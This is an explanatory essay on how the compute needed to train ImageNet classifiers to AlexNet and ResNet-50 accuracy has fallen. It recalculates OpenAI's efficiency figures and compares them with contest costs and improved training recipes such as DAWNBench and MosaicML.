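# The decline in compute needed to train an image classifier to ResNet-50 accuracy on ImageNet

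## What it means to measure progress at a fixed accuracy

Algorithmic efficiency in machine learning measures how little computation a training method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. A method that reaches the same performance with half the computation is twice as efficient. For image classification, the task of naming what a photograph shows, the record of such reductions goes back to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet set off a wave of interest in neural networks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020), then researchers at the AI company OpenAI, found that by 2019 matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less computation. They also made a smaller comparison at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a network from 2015, and found a tenfold fall.

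### The task and the score

The photographs come from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million images filed under nearly 22,000 nouns and noun phrases. From 2010 its organisers held a yearly contest on a smaller set with 1,000 classes, and that set became the standard test for image classifiers. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and search engines, then paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the object in question. Since 2012 the set has held 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the contest's tests. Some of the classes are similar (120 are breeds of dog), but the labels are fairly accurate. A manual check of 1,500 test images found five mistakes.

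A classifier gives each of the 1,000 classes a score for every photograph. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the highest-scoring class is the correct one. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five highest. Top-5 accuracy is useful because each photograph has only one label but many show several objects, so a network that ranks an unlabelled object first may not have made a mistake. Random guessing would give 0.1% top-1 and 0.5% top-5 accuracy.

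*Models and pre-trained weights*, the documentation for pretrained networks in the PyTorch software library, lists AlexNet at 56.5% top-1 and 79.1% top-5 accuracy, and the older version of ResNet-50 at 76.1% and 92.9%. Hernandez and Brown used the two top-5 figures as their targets. The AlexNet target is below the 83.0% that the original paper reported. Part of this gap may arise because Hernandez and Brown scored every network on a single central crop of each image, which not all of the original papers did.

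The ImageNet contest ranked entries by accuracy alone. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% for AlexNet in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts that by then the organisers had no more use for the classification track and retired it. These results are hard to convert into a rate of progress. Hernandez and Brown point out that a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than a rise from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points. The first removes nearly all the remaining errors, while the second removes fewer than half. A network may also score higher because it has a better design or because it used more compute, and accuracy alone cannot separate the two.

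Sorting algorithms are easy to compare because every correct one produces the same sorted list, so they differ only in how much computation they use. Fixing the accuracy in advance allows a similar comparison of image classifiers, based on the computation each network needs to reach that accuracy. Hernandez and Brown count this computation in arithmetic operations rather than dollars or hours, so that gains from faster and cheaper chips are not mistaken for better methods.

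### Counting the operations

A neural network turns an image into scores by way of a large number of adjustable values called weights; AlexNet has about 61 million. During training, the network first computes its scores for an image, which is the forward pass. The training program then works back through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, which is the backward pass, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. One run through all the training images is an epoch. The total is then

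training compute = epochs × operations per image × images per epoch × 3

"Operations per image" counts only the forward pass. Multiplying by 3 adds the backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations. For each layer, the program has to calculate how the error changes with the layer's weights and how it changes with the layer's inputs, which it needs to carry the calculation back to the layer before. Each of these takes about as many operations as the forward pass through that layer. The first layer needs only the calculation for its weights, since no layer comes before it. The research organisation Epoch AI checked this reasoning with a profiling tool. The backward pass can take from one to three times as many operations as the forward pass, but the ratio stays close to two for large training batches and deep convolutional networks (those that slide small filters across the image),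 like the networks in this comparison.

PyTorch's recipe trains AlexNet for 90 epochs, and one forward pass takes 0.77 billion operations. With 1.28 million images per epoch, this gives

90 × (0.77 × 10^9) × (1.28 × 10^6) × 3 = 2.66 × 10^17 FLOP

where a FLOP is one floating-point operation. A convenient larger unit is the teraflop/s-day, the work done in a day at a trillion operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^16 FLOP. AlexNet comes to 3.1 of these. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, needs only 4 epochs at 0.39 billion operations per image to reach the same accuracy. That is 5.99 × 10^15 FLOP, or 0.069 teraflop/s-days, and dividing 3.1 by 0.069 gives the factor of 44.

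Hernandez and Brown's appendix contains two errors. It lists AlexNet at 266.1 under the heading "teraflop/s-days", but 266.1 is in units of 10^15 FLOP, so every entry in that column is 86.4 times too large for its heading. The formula below the table also omits the factor of 3, although the entries include it. Neither error affects the 44-fold reduction, because both apply equally to AlexNet and EfficientNet.

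Compute figures also depend on what counts as an operation. Hernandez and Brown used a tool called *pytorch-OpCounter*, which counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an earlier survey of the compute behind well-known AI results, counts them as two and puts AlexNet at 5.4 teraflop/s-days instead of 3.1. Absolute figures from different sources can differ by nearly a factor of two for this reason alone, but ratios are unaffected as long as both figures use the same convention.

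### The AlexNet-level series

Hernandez and Brown trained most of their networks from public example code, with the suggested settings and little tuning, and recorded how many epochs each one took to match AlexNet's accuracy. They covered sixteen networks, including AlexNet. Five of the later networks each set a new low for the compute needed to reach that accuracy. The compute column in the table below converts their figures to true teraflop/s-days.

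| Network | Year | Epochs to AlexNet level | Billion operations per image | Teraflop/s-days | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 3.1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 4.3x |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 11x |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 25x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.069 | 44x |

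Each gain is the saving in epochs multiplied by the saving in operations per image, and the balance between the two varies considerably from row to row. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet but 2.6 times more operations per image. ShuffleNet v1 took three times as many epochs as GoogLeNet but needed far less compute overall because it used so few operations per image. EfficientNet-b0 used more operations per image than ShuffleNet v1 but needed only four epochs.

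A network that does very well at high accuracy can still be an inefficient way to reach a lower one. VGG-11, from 2014, is much more accurate than AlexNet when fully trained, but it took 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. ResNet-50 needed 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet to get there, a smaller gain than the older GoogLeNet's. Size is part of the explanation. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to suit the easier target, its efficiency at reaching that target rose 2.1 times.

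"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" credits the 44x reduction in training compute to sparser connections inside the networks, batch normalization (rescaling the signals between layers during training), residual connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past some layers), automated search for good designs, and a better match between a network's size and its target. This explanation is more informed opinion than measurement, because the paper reports only a few experiments that removed individual features and does not estimate how much each one contributed.

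A 44-fold fall in compute is about five and a half halvings. Over seven years, that is one halving every 15 or 16 months, and Hernandez and Brown give 16. (One of their summary tables lists the period as six years, which would imply 13 months, but the dates of the two networks fit seven.) They compare this with Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years in the computation a dollar buys, which gives an 11-fold gain over the same period. The two gains multiply because one reduces the number of operations and the other reduces the price of each. On these assumptions, training to AlexNet's accuracy became nearly 500 times cheaper.

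The series stops in 2019. OpenAI set up a public repository, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), and invited other researchers to submit new records, but the repository's last recorded change was in June 2020, less than two months after it was created.

### How choices move the result

AlexNet gained very little from the last third of its training. At epoch 62 of 90, its top-5 accuracy was 78.8%, 0.3 percentage points below its final accuracy. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if training had ended there, the overall gain would have been 30x instead of 44x. They note this as a limitation and offer no simple fix. The halving time changes much less than the overall gain, since a 30-fold fall over seven years still means a halving about every 17 months. The result is also sensitive to EfficientNet-b0's training time, which was only four epochs. Five epochs would have given 36x,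 and three would have given 59x.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, matters more. It usually starts high and is reduced during training. Hernandez and Brown first tried a stepped schedule, and many networks of quite different designs reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31 because the rate dropped tenfold after epoch 30. They then smoothed the decline for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 and made no meaningful difference to final accuracy. The EfficientNet figure also depends on an adjusted schedule. Its training normally begins with five epochs of warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs gradually to its full value, but that is longer than the four epochs in the table. Mingxing Tan, one of the network's creators, reran the training with one epoch of warm-up and supplied the numbers.

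The newer networks got a better schedule as well as a better design, which is a fair objection to the comparison. It has limited force for AlexNet, because the target is AlexNet's own final accuracy, which the schedule hardly changed. Adjusting the schedule also fits the definition of efficiency, which is the least compute a method needs, excluding the extra compute used under a poorly suited schedule. Even so, the schedule's factor of 2 to 4 is as large as most of the steps between one record and the next, so the factor of 44 measures networks together with their training schedules.

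Other omissions understate the gain. Researchers tuned the later networks for their own final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's quickly, so further tuning could only increase the gain. The series also starts from a gain of 1 with AlexNet in 2012, which leaves out any improvement AlexNet made over older methods. However, the count covers only the final training run, so it omits the automated search that produced EfficientNet's design. OpenAI had earlier estimated that a different search, which trained 12,800 candidate networks, took about 22,000 teraflop/s-days. That figure gives an idea of how much compute a comparison of final runs can leave out.

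These choices all concern how to measure progress towards 79.1%, but the target itself is also open to question. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), whose own statistical method gives a halving time of about nine months, argue in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that an easy target makes better algorithms look less important, because older networks can reach it with a modest increase in compute. If the target is hard enough, no realistic amount of compute would get an old network there, so nearly all the progress looks algorithmic. Their estimated halving time falls from 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy to 0.7 months at 88%, though most of that drop comes above 84%.

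The same difficulty affects measurements of progress in language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the apparent rate of progress depends on the scale of training and on which older algorithm serves as the baseline. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees that progress has favoured large training runs and suggests that this may be because developers were scaling up at the time and so looked for methods that suited large runs.

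Hernandez and Brown had a simpler version of this worry in 2020. If the pace of improvement depended heavily on the accuracy chosen, a halving of compute every 16 months would describe little beyond progress at AlexNet's accuracy. AlexNet cannot reach ResNet-50's 92.9% accuracy however long it trains, so they used ResNet-50 as a second starting point to test whether the compute needed for a harder target had fallen at a similar rate.

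## The direct measurement: ResNet-50 against EfficientNet

Hernandez and Brown call this second test a "shallow investigation", and it compares only two networks. The target is the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50, from 2015, which EfficientNet-b1 matched in 2019. They relied on private correspondence with EfficientNet-b1's creators, who said it needed 71 epochs and the same shortened warm-up as EfficientNet-b0, rather than training it themselves. They report a tenfold fall in training compute over the four years and a halving time of 17 months. They were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy, and took it as a sign that the rate of progress depends little on the accuracy chosen, though they did not rule out a dependence.

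These figures are inconsistent. A tenfold fall in four years is a halving every 14.4 months, not 17, and OpenAI's published compute figures for the two networks differ by a factor of 23. Recalculating from the published inputs shows that compute fell about seven- to ninefold over three and a half years, or halved every 13 to 15 months.

### How the two networks work

Most of the computation in both networks happens in convolutional layers. Each layer takes a stack of feature maps, called channels, and outputs another. With M input channels, N output channels and filters K pixels wide, an ordinary convolution performs M × N × K² multiplications at every position in the image.

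He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, developed ResNet-50 at Microsoft Research while working on a problem with deep networks. Adding layers should never make a network worse on its own training images, because the extra layers could simply copy their input. In practice, a plain network with 34 layers had a higher training error than one with 18. Their solution was to add each block's input x to its output, so that the block computes

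y = F(x) + x

where F(x) is the result of the block's own layers. These layers only have to learn a correction to x, and where copying is best, training can push F(x) towards zero. With these shortcuts, the 34-layer network's top-1 error fell from 28.5% to 25.0%, compared with 27.9% for an 18-layer network of the same type.

ResNet-50 also uses a kind of block that needs less computation, called a bottleneck. Early in the network, this block reduces 256 channels to 64 with 1 × 1 filters, applies 3 × 3 filters to the 64, and then restores the 256 channels with 1 × 1 filters. By the formula above, that takes 69,632 multiplications per position, compared with 589,824 for a single ordinary 3 × 3 layer on all 256 channels. As a result, ResNet-50 needs only 3.8 billion operations per image, compared with 3.6 billion for the less accurate 34-layer version.

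Tan and Le (2019) introduced EfficientNet at Google three and a half years later. They built it mainly from blocks that use depthwise convolutions, in which each filter covers only one channel and a 1 × 1 layer then mixes the channels. With M input channels, N output channels and K × K filters, this reduces the multiplications per position from M × N × K² to M × (K² + N). For 256 channels in and out and 3 × 3 filters, that is 67,840 multiplications, nearly nine times fewer than for an ordinary layer.

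An automated search chose how to arrange these blocks. Tan and Le took the set of possible designs from *MnasNet* (2018), an earlier Google project in which both had taken part. In MnasNet's search, a controller network proposes designs, each design gets a short training run, and the results steer the controller's next proposals. For EfficientNet, the score to maximise was

accuracy × (operations per image / 400 million)^−0.07

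The small negative exponent means that doubling the operations lowers the score by about 5%, so a design that needs twice as many operations must be about 5% more accurate, in relative terms, to get the same score. The search produced EfficientNet-b0, which needs 0.39 billion operations per image.

Tan and Le then enlarged b0 by a rule they call compound scaling. A network can grow in depth (more layers), width (more channels) or resolution (larger input images), and earlier designers usually increased only one of these. Compound scaling multiplies depth by 1.2^φ, width by 1.1^φ and resolution by 1.15^φ, where φ sets the overall size. Computation grows in proportion to depth and to the squares of width and resolution, so raising φ by one multiplies computation by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15², or about 2. When Tan and Le enlarged b0 to about 1.8 billion operations, compound scaling gave 81.1% top-1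 accuracy, while increasing depth, width or resolution alone gave at most 79.1%.

EfficientNet-b1 is the next size up from b0, at 0.70 billion operations per image, so compound scaling probably explains little of its advantage over ResNet-50. The base design and training settings matter more. Compound scaling took ResNet-50 to 78.8% top-1 accuracy at 16.7 billion operations, whereas b1 reaches 79.1% with 24 times fewer. Some of that gap comes from the training settings, since Ridnik, Lawen and colleagues got 79.0% in *TResNet* (2020) by training an ordinary ResNet-50 for 300 epochs with newer methods.

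### Recalculating the fall in compute

Training b1 for 71 epochs, with the formula used for AlexNet, takes

71 × (0.70 × 10^9) × (1.28 × 10^6) × 3 = 1.91 × 10^17 FLOP

or 2.2 teraflop/s-days. The table in OpenAI's announcement gives 0.75. Leaving out the factor of 3, which accounts for the backward pass, gives 0.74, very close to the published figure.

The same table lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50. Hernandez and Brown count 3.86 billion operations per image, so their standard 90 epochs come to 15.4 teraflop/s-days. He and colleagues trained for up to 600,000 steps of 256 images, which is 120 epochs and comes to 20.6. The listed 17 corresponds to 99 epochs. Without the factor of 3 that accounts for the backward pass, it would correspond to nearly 300. The ResNet-50 figure therefore appears to include the backward pass, while the EfficientNet figure appears to omit it. The reason for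 this difference is unknown. The paper's appendix shows calculations only for AlexNet's accuracy, and the calculations folder in OpenAI's public repository contains only a placeholder file.

OpenAI's table dates ResNet-50 to 10 January 2015, but Kaiming He and colleagues posted their paper on 10 December 2015. EfficientNet followed on 28 May 2019, so the interval is 41.6 months, not the 52.6 months implied by the table. The halving time is the interval divided by the base-2 logarithm of the fall in compute. The table below gives the halving time for the actual interval and for the four years stated in OpenAI's paper.

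| Figures used | ResNet-50 (teraflop/s-days) | EfficientNet-b1 (teraflop/s-days) | Fall in compute | Halving time over 41.6 months | Halving time over 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 for 90 epochs, b1 recalculated | 15.4 | 2.2 | 7.0x | 14.8 months | 17.1 months |
| OpenAI's ResNet-50 figure, b1 recalculated | 17 | 2.2 | 7.7x | 14.1 months | 16.3 months |
| ResNet-50 for 120 epochs, b1 recalculated | 20.6 | 2.2 | 9.3x | 12.9 months | 14.9 months |
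| OpenAI's printed factor | – | – | 10x | 12.5 months | 14.4 months |
| OpenAI's two compute figures | 17 | 0.75 | 23x | 9.2 months | 10.6 months |

The 90-epoch row best fits the rest of the paper, because Hernandez and Brown trained their networks for 90 epochs and their own ResNet-50 reached 92.8%, almost exactly the target. It is also the only row that gives 17 months over four years. The printed factor of 10 gives only 15.8 months, even over the longer interval in OpenAI's table. Tan and Le's slightly higher count for ResNet-50, 4.1 billion operations per image, would raise the factor from 7.0 to 7.4.

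The factor of 23 is the least credible because it seems to come from comparing full training with forward passes alone. It gives a halving time of 9.2 months, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of nine months but doesn't support it.

Hernandez and Brown's main conclusion still holds after these corrections. The compute needed for ResNet-50's accuracy halved every 13 to 15 months, slightly faster than the 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy, but the two series cover different years. Over the same 41.6 months, the lowest compute for AlexNet's accuracy fell from GoogLeNet's 0.71 teraflop/s-days to EfficientNet-b0's 0.069, halving every 12.4 months. Starting from GoogLeNet's publication in September 2014 instead gives a halving every 16.8 months. The rates at the two accuracies therefore agree about as closely as such rough measurements could show. But two accuracy levels, with an EfficientNet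 as the final network at both, are little evidence of how the rate behaves at higher accuracies.

### When to stop each run

The comparison counts all of ResNet-50's training but only the part of EfficientNet-b1's training before it reached the target. b1 reached it at 71 epochs, about a fifth of the 350 epochs for which EfficientNets normally train. *Training EfficientNets at Supercomputer Scale* (Wongpanich, Pham and colleagues, 2020) also used 350 epochs, for a fair comparison with the original results. A full run of b1 would take 10.9 teraflop/s-days, only 1.4 times less than 90 epochs of ResNet-50, although it would end at a higher accuracy, 94.4%. A full run of the smaller b0, which finishes at 93.3%, would still use only 2.5 times less compute than ResNet-50.

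Stopping a run once it reaches the target fits the definition of efficiency. The bias comes from the baseline, because the last part of a training run often adds very little accuracy, as it did for AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown do not report how much accuracy ResNet-50 gained at the end of its training. If a slightly lower target had let ResNet-50 stop after 62 of its 90 epochs, as AlexNet could have, and EfficientNet-b1 had still taken 71 epochs, compute would have fallen 4.8x instead of 7.0x, and the halving time would have been about 18 months.

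The learning rate may bias the result in the opposite direction. Tan and Le's schedule lowers it by 3% every 2.4 epochs, so at epoch 71 it is still about 40% of its initial value. Lowering the learning rate often raises accuracy quickly, as it did in the runs aimed at AlexNet's accuracy. If the 71-epoch run followed the published schedule apart from its shorter warm-up, b1 might have reached the target sooner with a learning rate that fell faster.

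A different size of EfficientNet might also have needed less compute. The smaller b0 uses fewer operations per image, so it would need less compute than b1 if it reached 92.9% within 127 epochs. The larger b2, at 1.0 billion operations per image, would have to reach that accuracy within 49 epochs. Hernandez and Brown don't report how many epochs b0 or b2 took, so b1's 2.2 teraflop/s-days is best read as an upper limit on the compute the EfficientNet family needed.

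### Inference and actual speed

Hernandez and Brown separately compared the compute needed for inference, the use of a trained network to classify new images. They counted only the operations per image. EfficientNet-b0 matches ResNet-50's accuracy with 0.39 billion operations instead of 3.86 billion, a tenfold reduction. They correctly put the interval at three and a half years and the halving time at 13 months. At AlexNet's accuracy, they found an 18-fold reduction in five years with a version of ShuffleNet, or a halving every 15 months.

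They concluded that training and inference might improve at similar rates. Their figures at ResNet-50's accuracy, 17 months for training and 13 for inference, exaggerate the difference. Both comparisons run from the ResNet paper to the EfficientNet paper, but the training figure is based on an interval of four years and the inference figure on three and a half. Recalculated over the correct interval of three and a half years, the training figure is 13 to 15 months.

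Neither result measures running time on a real machine. Hernandez and Brown chose to count operations partly because, in their experience, arithmetic limits research training more often than memory or communication. EfficientNet is an exception on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most researchers use for training. Its depthwise and 1 × 1 convolutions do little arithmetic for each number the chip fetches from memory, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data.

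Ridnik and colleagues found that an Nvidia V100 GPU could train ResNet-50 on 805 images a second but EfficientNet-b1 on only 480. At those speeds, 90 epochs of ResNet-50 would take about 40 hours on one GPU, and 71 epochs of b1 would take about 53. EfficientNet-b1 would therefore take a third longer to reach the same accuracy, even though it needs seven times fewer operations. In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), Bello, Fedus and colleagues found a similar pattern on Google's chips, where their improved ResNets were 1.7 to 2.7 times faster than EfficientNets of similar accuracy.

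The inference saving also disappears on some hardware. *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) reports 510 images a second for b0 and 536 for ResNet-50 on an Nvidia P40. EfficientNet compares better on CPUs. On a single Intel core, Tan and Le found b1 to be 5.7 times faster than ResNet-152, a larger version of ResNet-50 that needs 16 times as many operations as b1.

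The operation counts are still correct, but these timings show that a sevenfold fall in operations does not cut training time or cost by the same factor. Contests that rank entries by time or cost may therefore favour networks other than those with the fewest operations. Software written specifically for depthwise convolutions could narrow the gap.

### The cost of the search

The figure for EfficientNet-b1, like the one for b0, leaves out the compute used to search for the design. Tan and Le do not say how much compute their search took, but MnasNet's search can serve as a guide. It trained about 8,000 candidate networks for five epochs each, using 64 of Google's TPUv2 devices for four and a half days.

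If the average candidate needed as many operations per image as b0, that search took about 690 teraflop/s-days. This is more than 300 times the compute for b1's 71 epochs and about 45 times that of a full ResNet-50 run. Each training run with b1 instead of ResNet-50 saves about 13 teraflop/s-days, so it would take roughly 50 runs to save as much compute as a search of that size used. For a network in wide use, the search's share of compute per run soon becomes negligible. For one laboratory training one classifier, including the search would make b1 take far more compute than ResNet-50. This comparison also omits the experiments behind ResNet-50, which He and colleagues designed by hand after training many variants.

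Most of the saving was possible without the search. One of the larger versions of MobileNetV2, a hand-designed network, reached 92.5% top-5 accuracy, less than half a point below the target, with 0.585 billion operations per image, 6.6 times fewer than ResNet-50. *MnasNet* reports that a searched network, MnasNet-A3, reached 93.3% with 0.403 billion, almost the same as b0. The efficient building blocks therefore probably gave most of the reduction per image, and the search a smaller part. These counts are for inference and don't measure how quickly either network trains to 92.9%. Including searched networks in a measure of progress is a matter of judgement, and Erdil and Besiroglu leave them out of their data.

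### The public tracker

When OpenAI opened its repository to submissions, it acknowledged that more efficient methods probably existed already. The repository has separate tables for AlexNet-level and ResNet-50-level accuracy, and two for machine translation. To submit a result, a researcher had to propose a change to the tables and include the supporting calculations.

For the image tables, OpenAI allowed no training data except ImageNet. Entrants could alter the images automatically, for example by cropping them, but could not add other images or human captions. Without this rule, a network already trained on a much larger collection could reach 92.9% after a few epochs on ImageNet, and the table would omit most of the compute used to train it.

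A copy of the repository from 2025 still has only the original two entries at ResNet-50's accuracy. It also still has the unexplained 0.75 and the incorrect January 2015 date.

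## Contests and training recipes at about the same accuracy

Outside OpenAI's tracker, teams had been competing since 2017 to reach roughly ResNet-50's accuracy quickly and cheaply. Their results cover cost and running time. Some also keep the network fixed and improve only its training, so they isolate the effect of better training, which the comparison of ResNet-50 with EfficientNet could not do.

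### DAWNBench

Stanford University's DAWN group opened the DAWNBench contest in November 2017. Entrants trained a network until it reached 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, just above ResNet-50's 92.9%. The organisers recorded the training time and, for rented cloud machines, the cost. The contest formally closed in April 2018, but entries kept arriving until March 2020. The table below gives some of the results the group published. The last column shows each cost divided by the training time and the number of machines.

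| Date | Entrant | Network | Hardware | Time | Cost | Price per machine-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2017 | Stanford | ResNet-152 | 4 M60 GPUs | 13 days 11 h | $2,323.39 | $7.20 |
| Oct 2017 | Stanford | ResNet-152 | 8 K80 GPUs | 10 days 4 h | $1,112.64 | $4.56 |
| Jan 2018 | DIUx | ResNet-50 | 8 V100 GPUs | 14 h 38 min | $358.22 | $24.48 |
| Apr 2018 | fast.ai | ResNet-50 | 8 V100 GPUs | 2 h 57 min | $72.40 | $24.48 |
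| Apr 2018 | Google | ResNet-50 | Cloud TPU | 8 h 53 min | $58.53 | $6.59 |
| Sep 2018 | Google | ResNet-50 | Cloud TPU | 2 h 45 min | $12.60 | $4.60 |
| Mar 2020 | Alibaba | ResNet-50 | 1 cloud machine | 21 min 38 s | $7.43 | $20.61 |
| Mar 2020 | Alibaba | ResNet-50 | 16 cloud machines | 2 min 38 s | $14.42 | $20.53 |

The cost fell 184-fold in eleven months, from the more expensive Stanford baseline to Google's $12.60. (Hernandez and Brown's paper dates the $12.60 entry to 2017, but the contest's table gives September 2018.) Alibaba's $7.43 entry brings the total reduction to 313-fold.

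The starting cost is uncertain, however. The fall to $12.60 is only 88-fold when measured from the cheaper baseline. Stanford also seems to have swapped the two hourly prices, since Amazon listed the K80 machine at $7.20 and the M60 machine at $4.56. If the prices are swapped back, the baselines cost about $1,760 and $1,470, and the fall is 139-fold or 117-fold.

### What a dollar figure contains

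The cost of a training run on one rented machine is

cost = operations × price per hour / operations completed per hour

Hernandez and Brown measured only the first of these three quantities. The second depends on the cloud company, and the third depends on the chip's peak speed and how much of it the program uses.

Comparing entries run on the same type of machine partly separates the effects of newer chips and cheaper rental from other gains. Between April and September 2018, the cost of Google's ResNet-50 runs on a Cloud TPU fell 4.6-fold. A lower hourly price accounts for a factor of 1.4 and a shorter run for a factor of 3.2. On Amazon's machine with eight V100s, training time fell fivefold in three months while the price stayed at $24.48 an hour, so neither newer chips nor cheaper rental can explain that gain. It came from some mixture of fewer operations and better use of the chips,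 but times and prices alone aren't enough to separate the two.

In *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, Coleman, Kang and colleagues found that some of the leading entries underused the V100's Tensor Cores, its fast circuits for matrix arithmetic, by up to a factor of ten. Runs spread over several machines often spent more than half their time exchanging data.

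The 184-fold fall in dollars therefore doesn't conflict with the tenfold fall in FLOP that Hernandez and Brown reported, or with the seven- to ninefold fall on recalculation. Stanford's baselines used ResNet-152, which needs about three times as many operations per image as ResNet-50, so part of the saving came from choosing a smaller network that had existed since 2015. The $12.60 run trained ResNet-50, which is also the starting point of the FLOP comparison, so its only algorithmic gain by that measure would be whatever its programmers saved by training for fewer epochs or on smaller images. Most of the remaining saving in dollars came from chips, rental prices and utilisation.

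Faster training can also cost more. Alibaba's sixteen machines finished 8.2 times sooner than one machine but cost almost twice as much. Faster training can require more computation too. In MLPerf, a later contest that Coleman and colleagues also studied, going from one Nvidia server to 80 made ResNet-50 training 21.6 times faster. The 80 servers processed 28.2 times as many images per second, but they averaged over many more images before each weight update, so they needed 82 epochs instead of 63 and used 30% more operations.

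The low costs in DAWNBench seem to be real. When Coleman and colleagues reran leading entries, the coefficient of variation in training time was at most 12.2%. Several entries fell short of 93% accuracy on some runs, particularly those with progressive resizing, which trains on small images first and larger ones later. The researchers also collected 2,864 new photographs from Flickr to check that entrants had not merely tuned their networks to the validation images. The contest's ResNet-50s scored 91.3% to 92.6% on these, against 92.2% for an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50. Some of the fast recipes may have given up a little accuracy, but not enough to explain savings of this size.

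DAWNBench is good evidence that someone could train to 93% accuracy for $7.43 in March 2020, but it doesn't reliably show how fast costs fall in general. The 184-fold fall works out to a halving every six or seven weeks, while over the next eighteen months the lowest cost fell by a factor of only 1.7, or a halving about every two years. The first rate mostly reflects how quickly skilled engineers can improve on an untuned baseline.

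### Better recipes for the same network

In 2022 MosaicML set out to train ResNet-50 as efficiently as possible while leaving its architecture almost unchanged. Leavitt's *Mosaic ResNet Deep Dive* describes three recipes for different accuracies. The shortest, called Mild, reached 75.9% top-1 accuracy in 23.8 minutes on eight Nvidia A100s, compared with 28.7 minutes for Nvidia's contest entry on the same number of A100s. MosaicML also reached 76.6% in 25.3 minutes, 7.1 times faster than the 180 minutes a standard recipe took.

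Some of Mild's changes directly reduce the number of operations. Progressive resizing does this by shrinking images, since halving an image's width and height removes about three quarters of the work. FixRes saves operations in the same way, by training at a lower resolution than is used for testing.

Other changes add a little work to each step but help the network learn more from each epoch, so training needs fewer epochs. Label smoothing slightly softens the all-or-nothing labels. A running average of the weights evens out the fluctuations of individual training steps, and BlurPool blurs the feature maps before the network shrinks them. The Mild recipe also scores each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

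Two changes shorten training without reducing the network's arithmetic. A faster data loader, FFCV, keeps the GPUs supplied with images, and a memory format called channels last stores the data in an order that the GPUs can process faster.

Leavitt doesn't divide the 7.1x between these groups, but a rough estimate is possible from his throughput figures. If the standard recipe ran for the usual 90 epochs in its 180 minutes, it processed about 10,700 images a second. Mild processed about 22,000 a second on comparable machines, or about 26 epochs in 25.3 minutes. Mild therefore used 3.5 times fewer images and processed them about twice as fast. Channels last accounts for roughly a factor of 1.4 of the extra speed, since it alone raised the standard recipe to 15,422 images a second. The remaining factor of 1.4 came from smaller images, faster loading or both. The number of operations thus fell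 by a factor of between 3.5 and 5, and the rest of the 7.1x saved time without reducing operations.

The best recipe also depends on the target accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimization, a method that computes two sets of gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights) instead of one, roughly halves training speed whenever it is active. MosaicML left it out of its Mild recipe but used it on some steps of the longer recipes, where the extra accuracy justified the extra time. None of more than 500 development runs without random image distortions exceeded 79.87% accuracy, but at a target of 76% those distortions mostly slow training down.

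### How much of EfficientNet's lead came from training

If better training can save this much compute on an unchanged ResNet-50, then some of EfficientNet's advantage over it comes from the training recipe. Bello and colleagues tested this by training older ResNets with methods like those used for EfficientNets. Training changes alone raised the top-1 accuracy of ResNet-200, a much deeper relative of ResNet-50, from 79.0% to 82.2%. Two small changes to the architecture then raised it to 83.4%, so training accounted for nearly three quarters of the total improvement. The largest single gains came from label smoothing (1.3 points) and a weaker penalty on large weights (1.5 points), although the second helped only in combination with other changes.

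ResNet-RS-50, an improved version of ResNet-50, reached 78.8%, almost level with EfficientNet-B1's 79.1%. The original ResNet-50 is three points below B1 and uses 5.5 times as many operations per image. ResNet-RS-50 uses 3.3 times as many as B1, partly because it works on smaller images. Better training and minor adjustments therefore removed most of the accuracy gap and much of the gap in operations.

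However, these accuracies were measured after full training, which took 350 epochs instead of the 90 used for the ResNet-200 baseline. Longer training alone made that network slightly less accurate, and it helped only when combined with methods that prevent overfitting, the memorising of training images. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the sevenfold saving in compute at 92.9% top-5 accuracy would disappear if both networks had equally good training recipes.

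Like the ordinary ResNet-50, ResNet-RS-50 trains faster than B1 even though it requires more arithmetic. A training step takes 0.31 seconds for ResNet-RS-50 and 0.82 seconds for B1 on a V100, and 70 and 150 milliseconds on Google's TPUv3.

### Gains from the training algorithm alone

AlgoPerf, a competition run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is even narrower. It fixes the network, data and hardware, and entrants may change little besides the algorithm that adjusts the weights. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) reports on the first round, in which 18 entries trained eight models on eight V100s. One of the models was ResNet-50, with a target of 77.4% top-1 accuracy, 1.3 points above the usual 76.1%.

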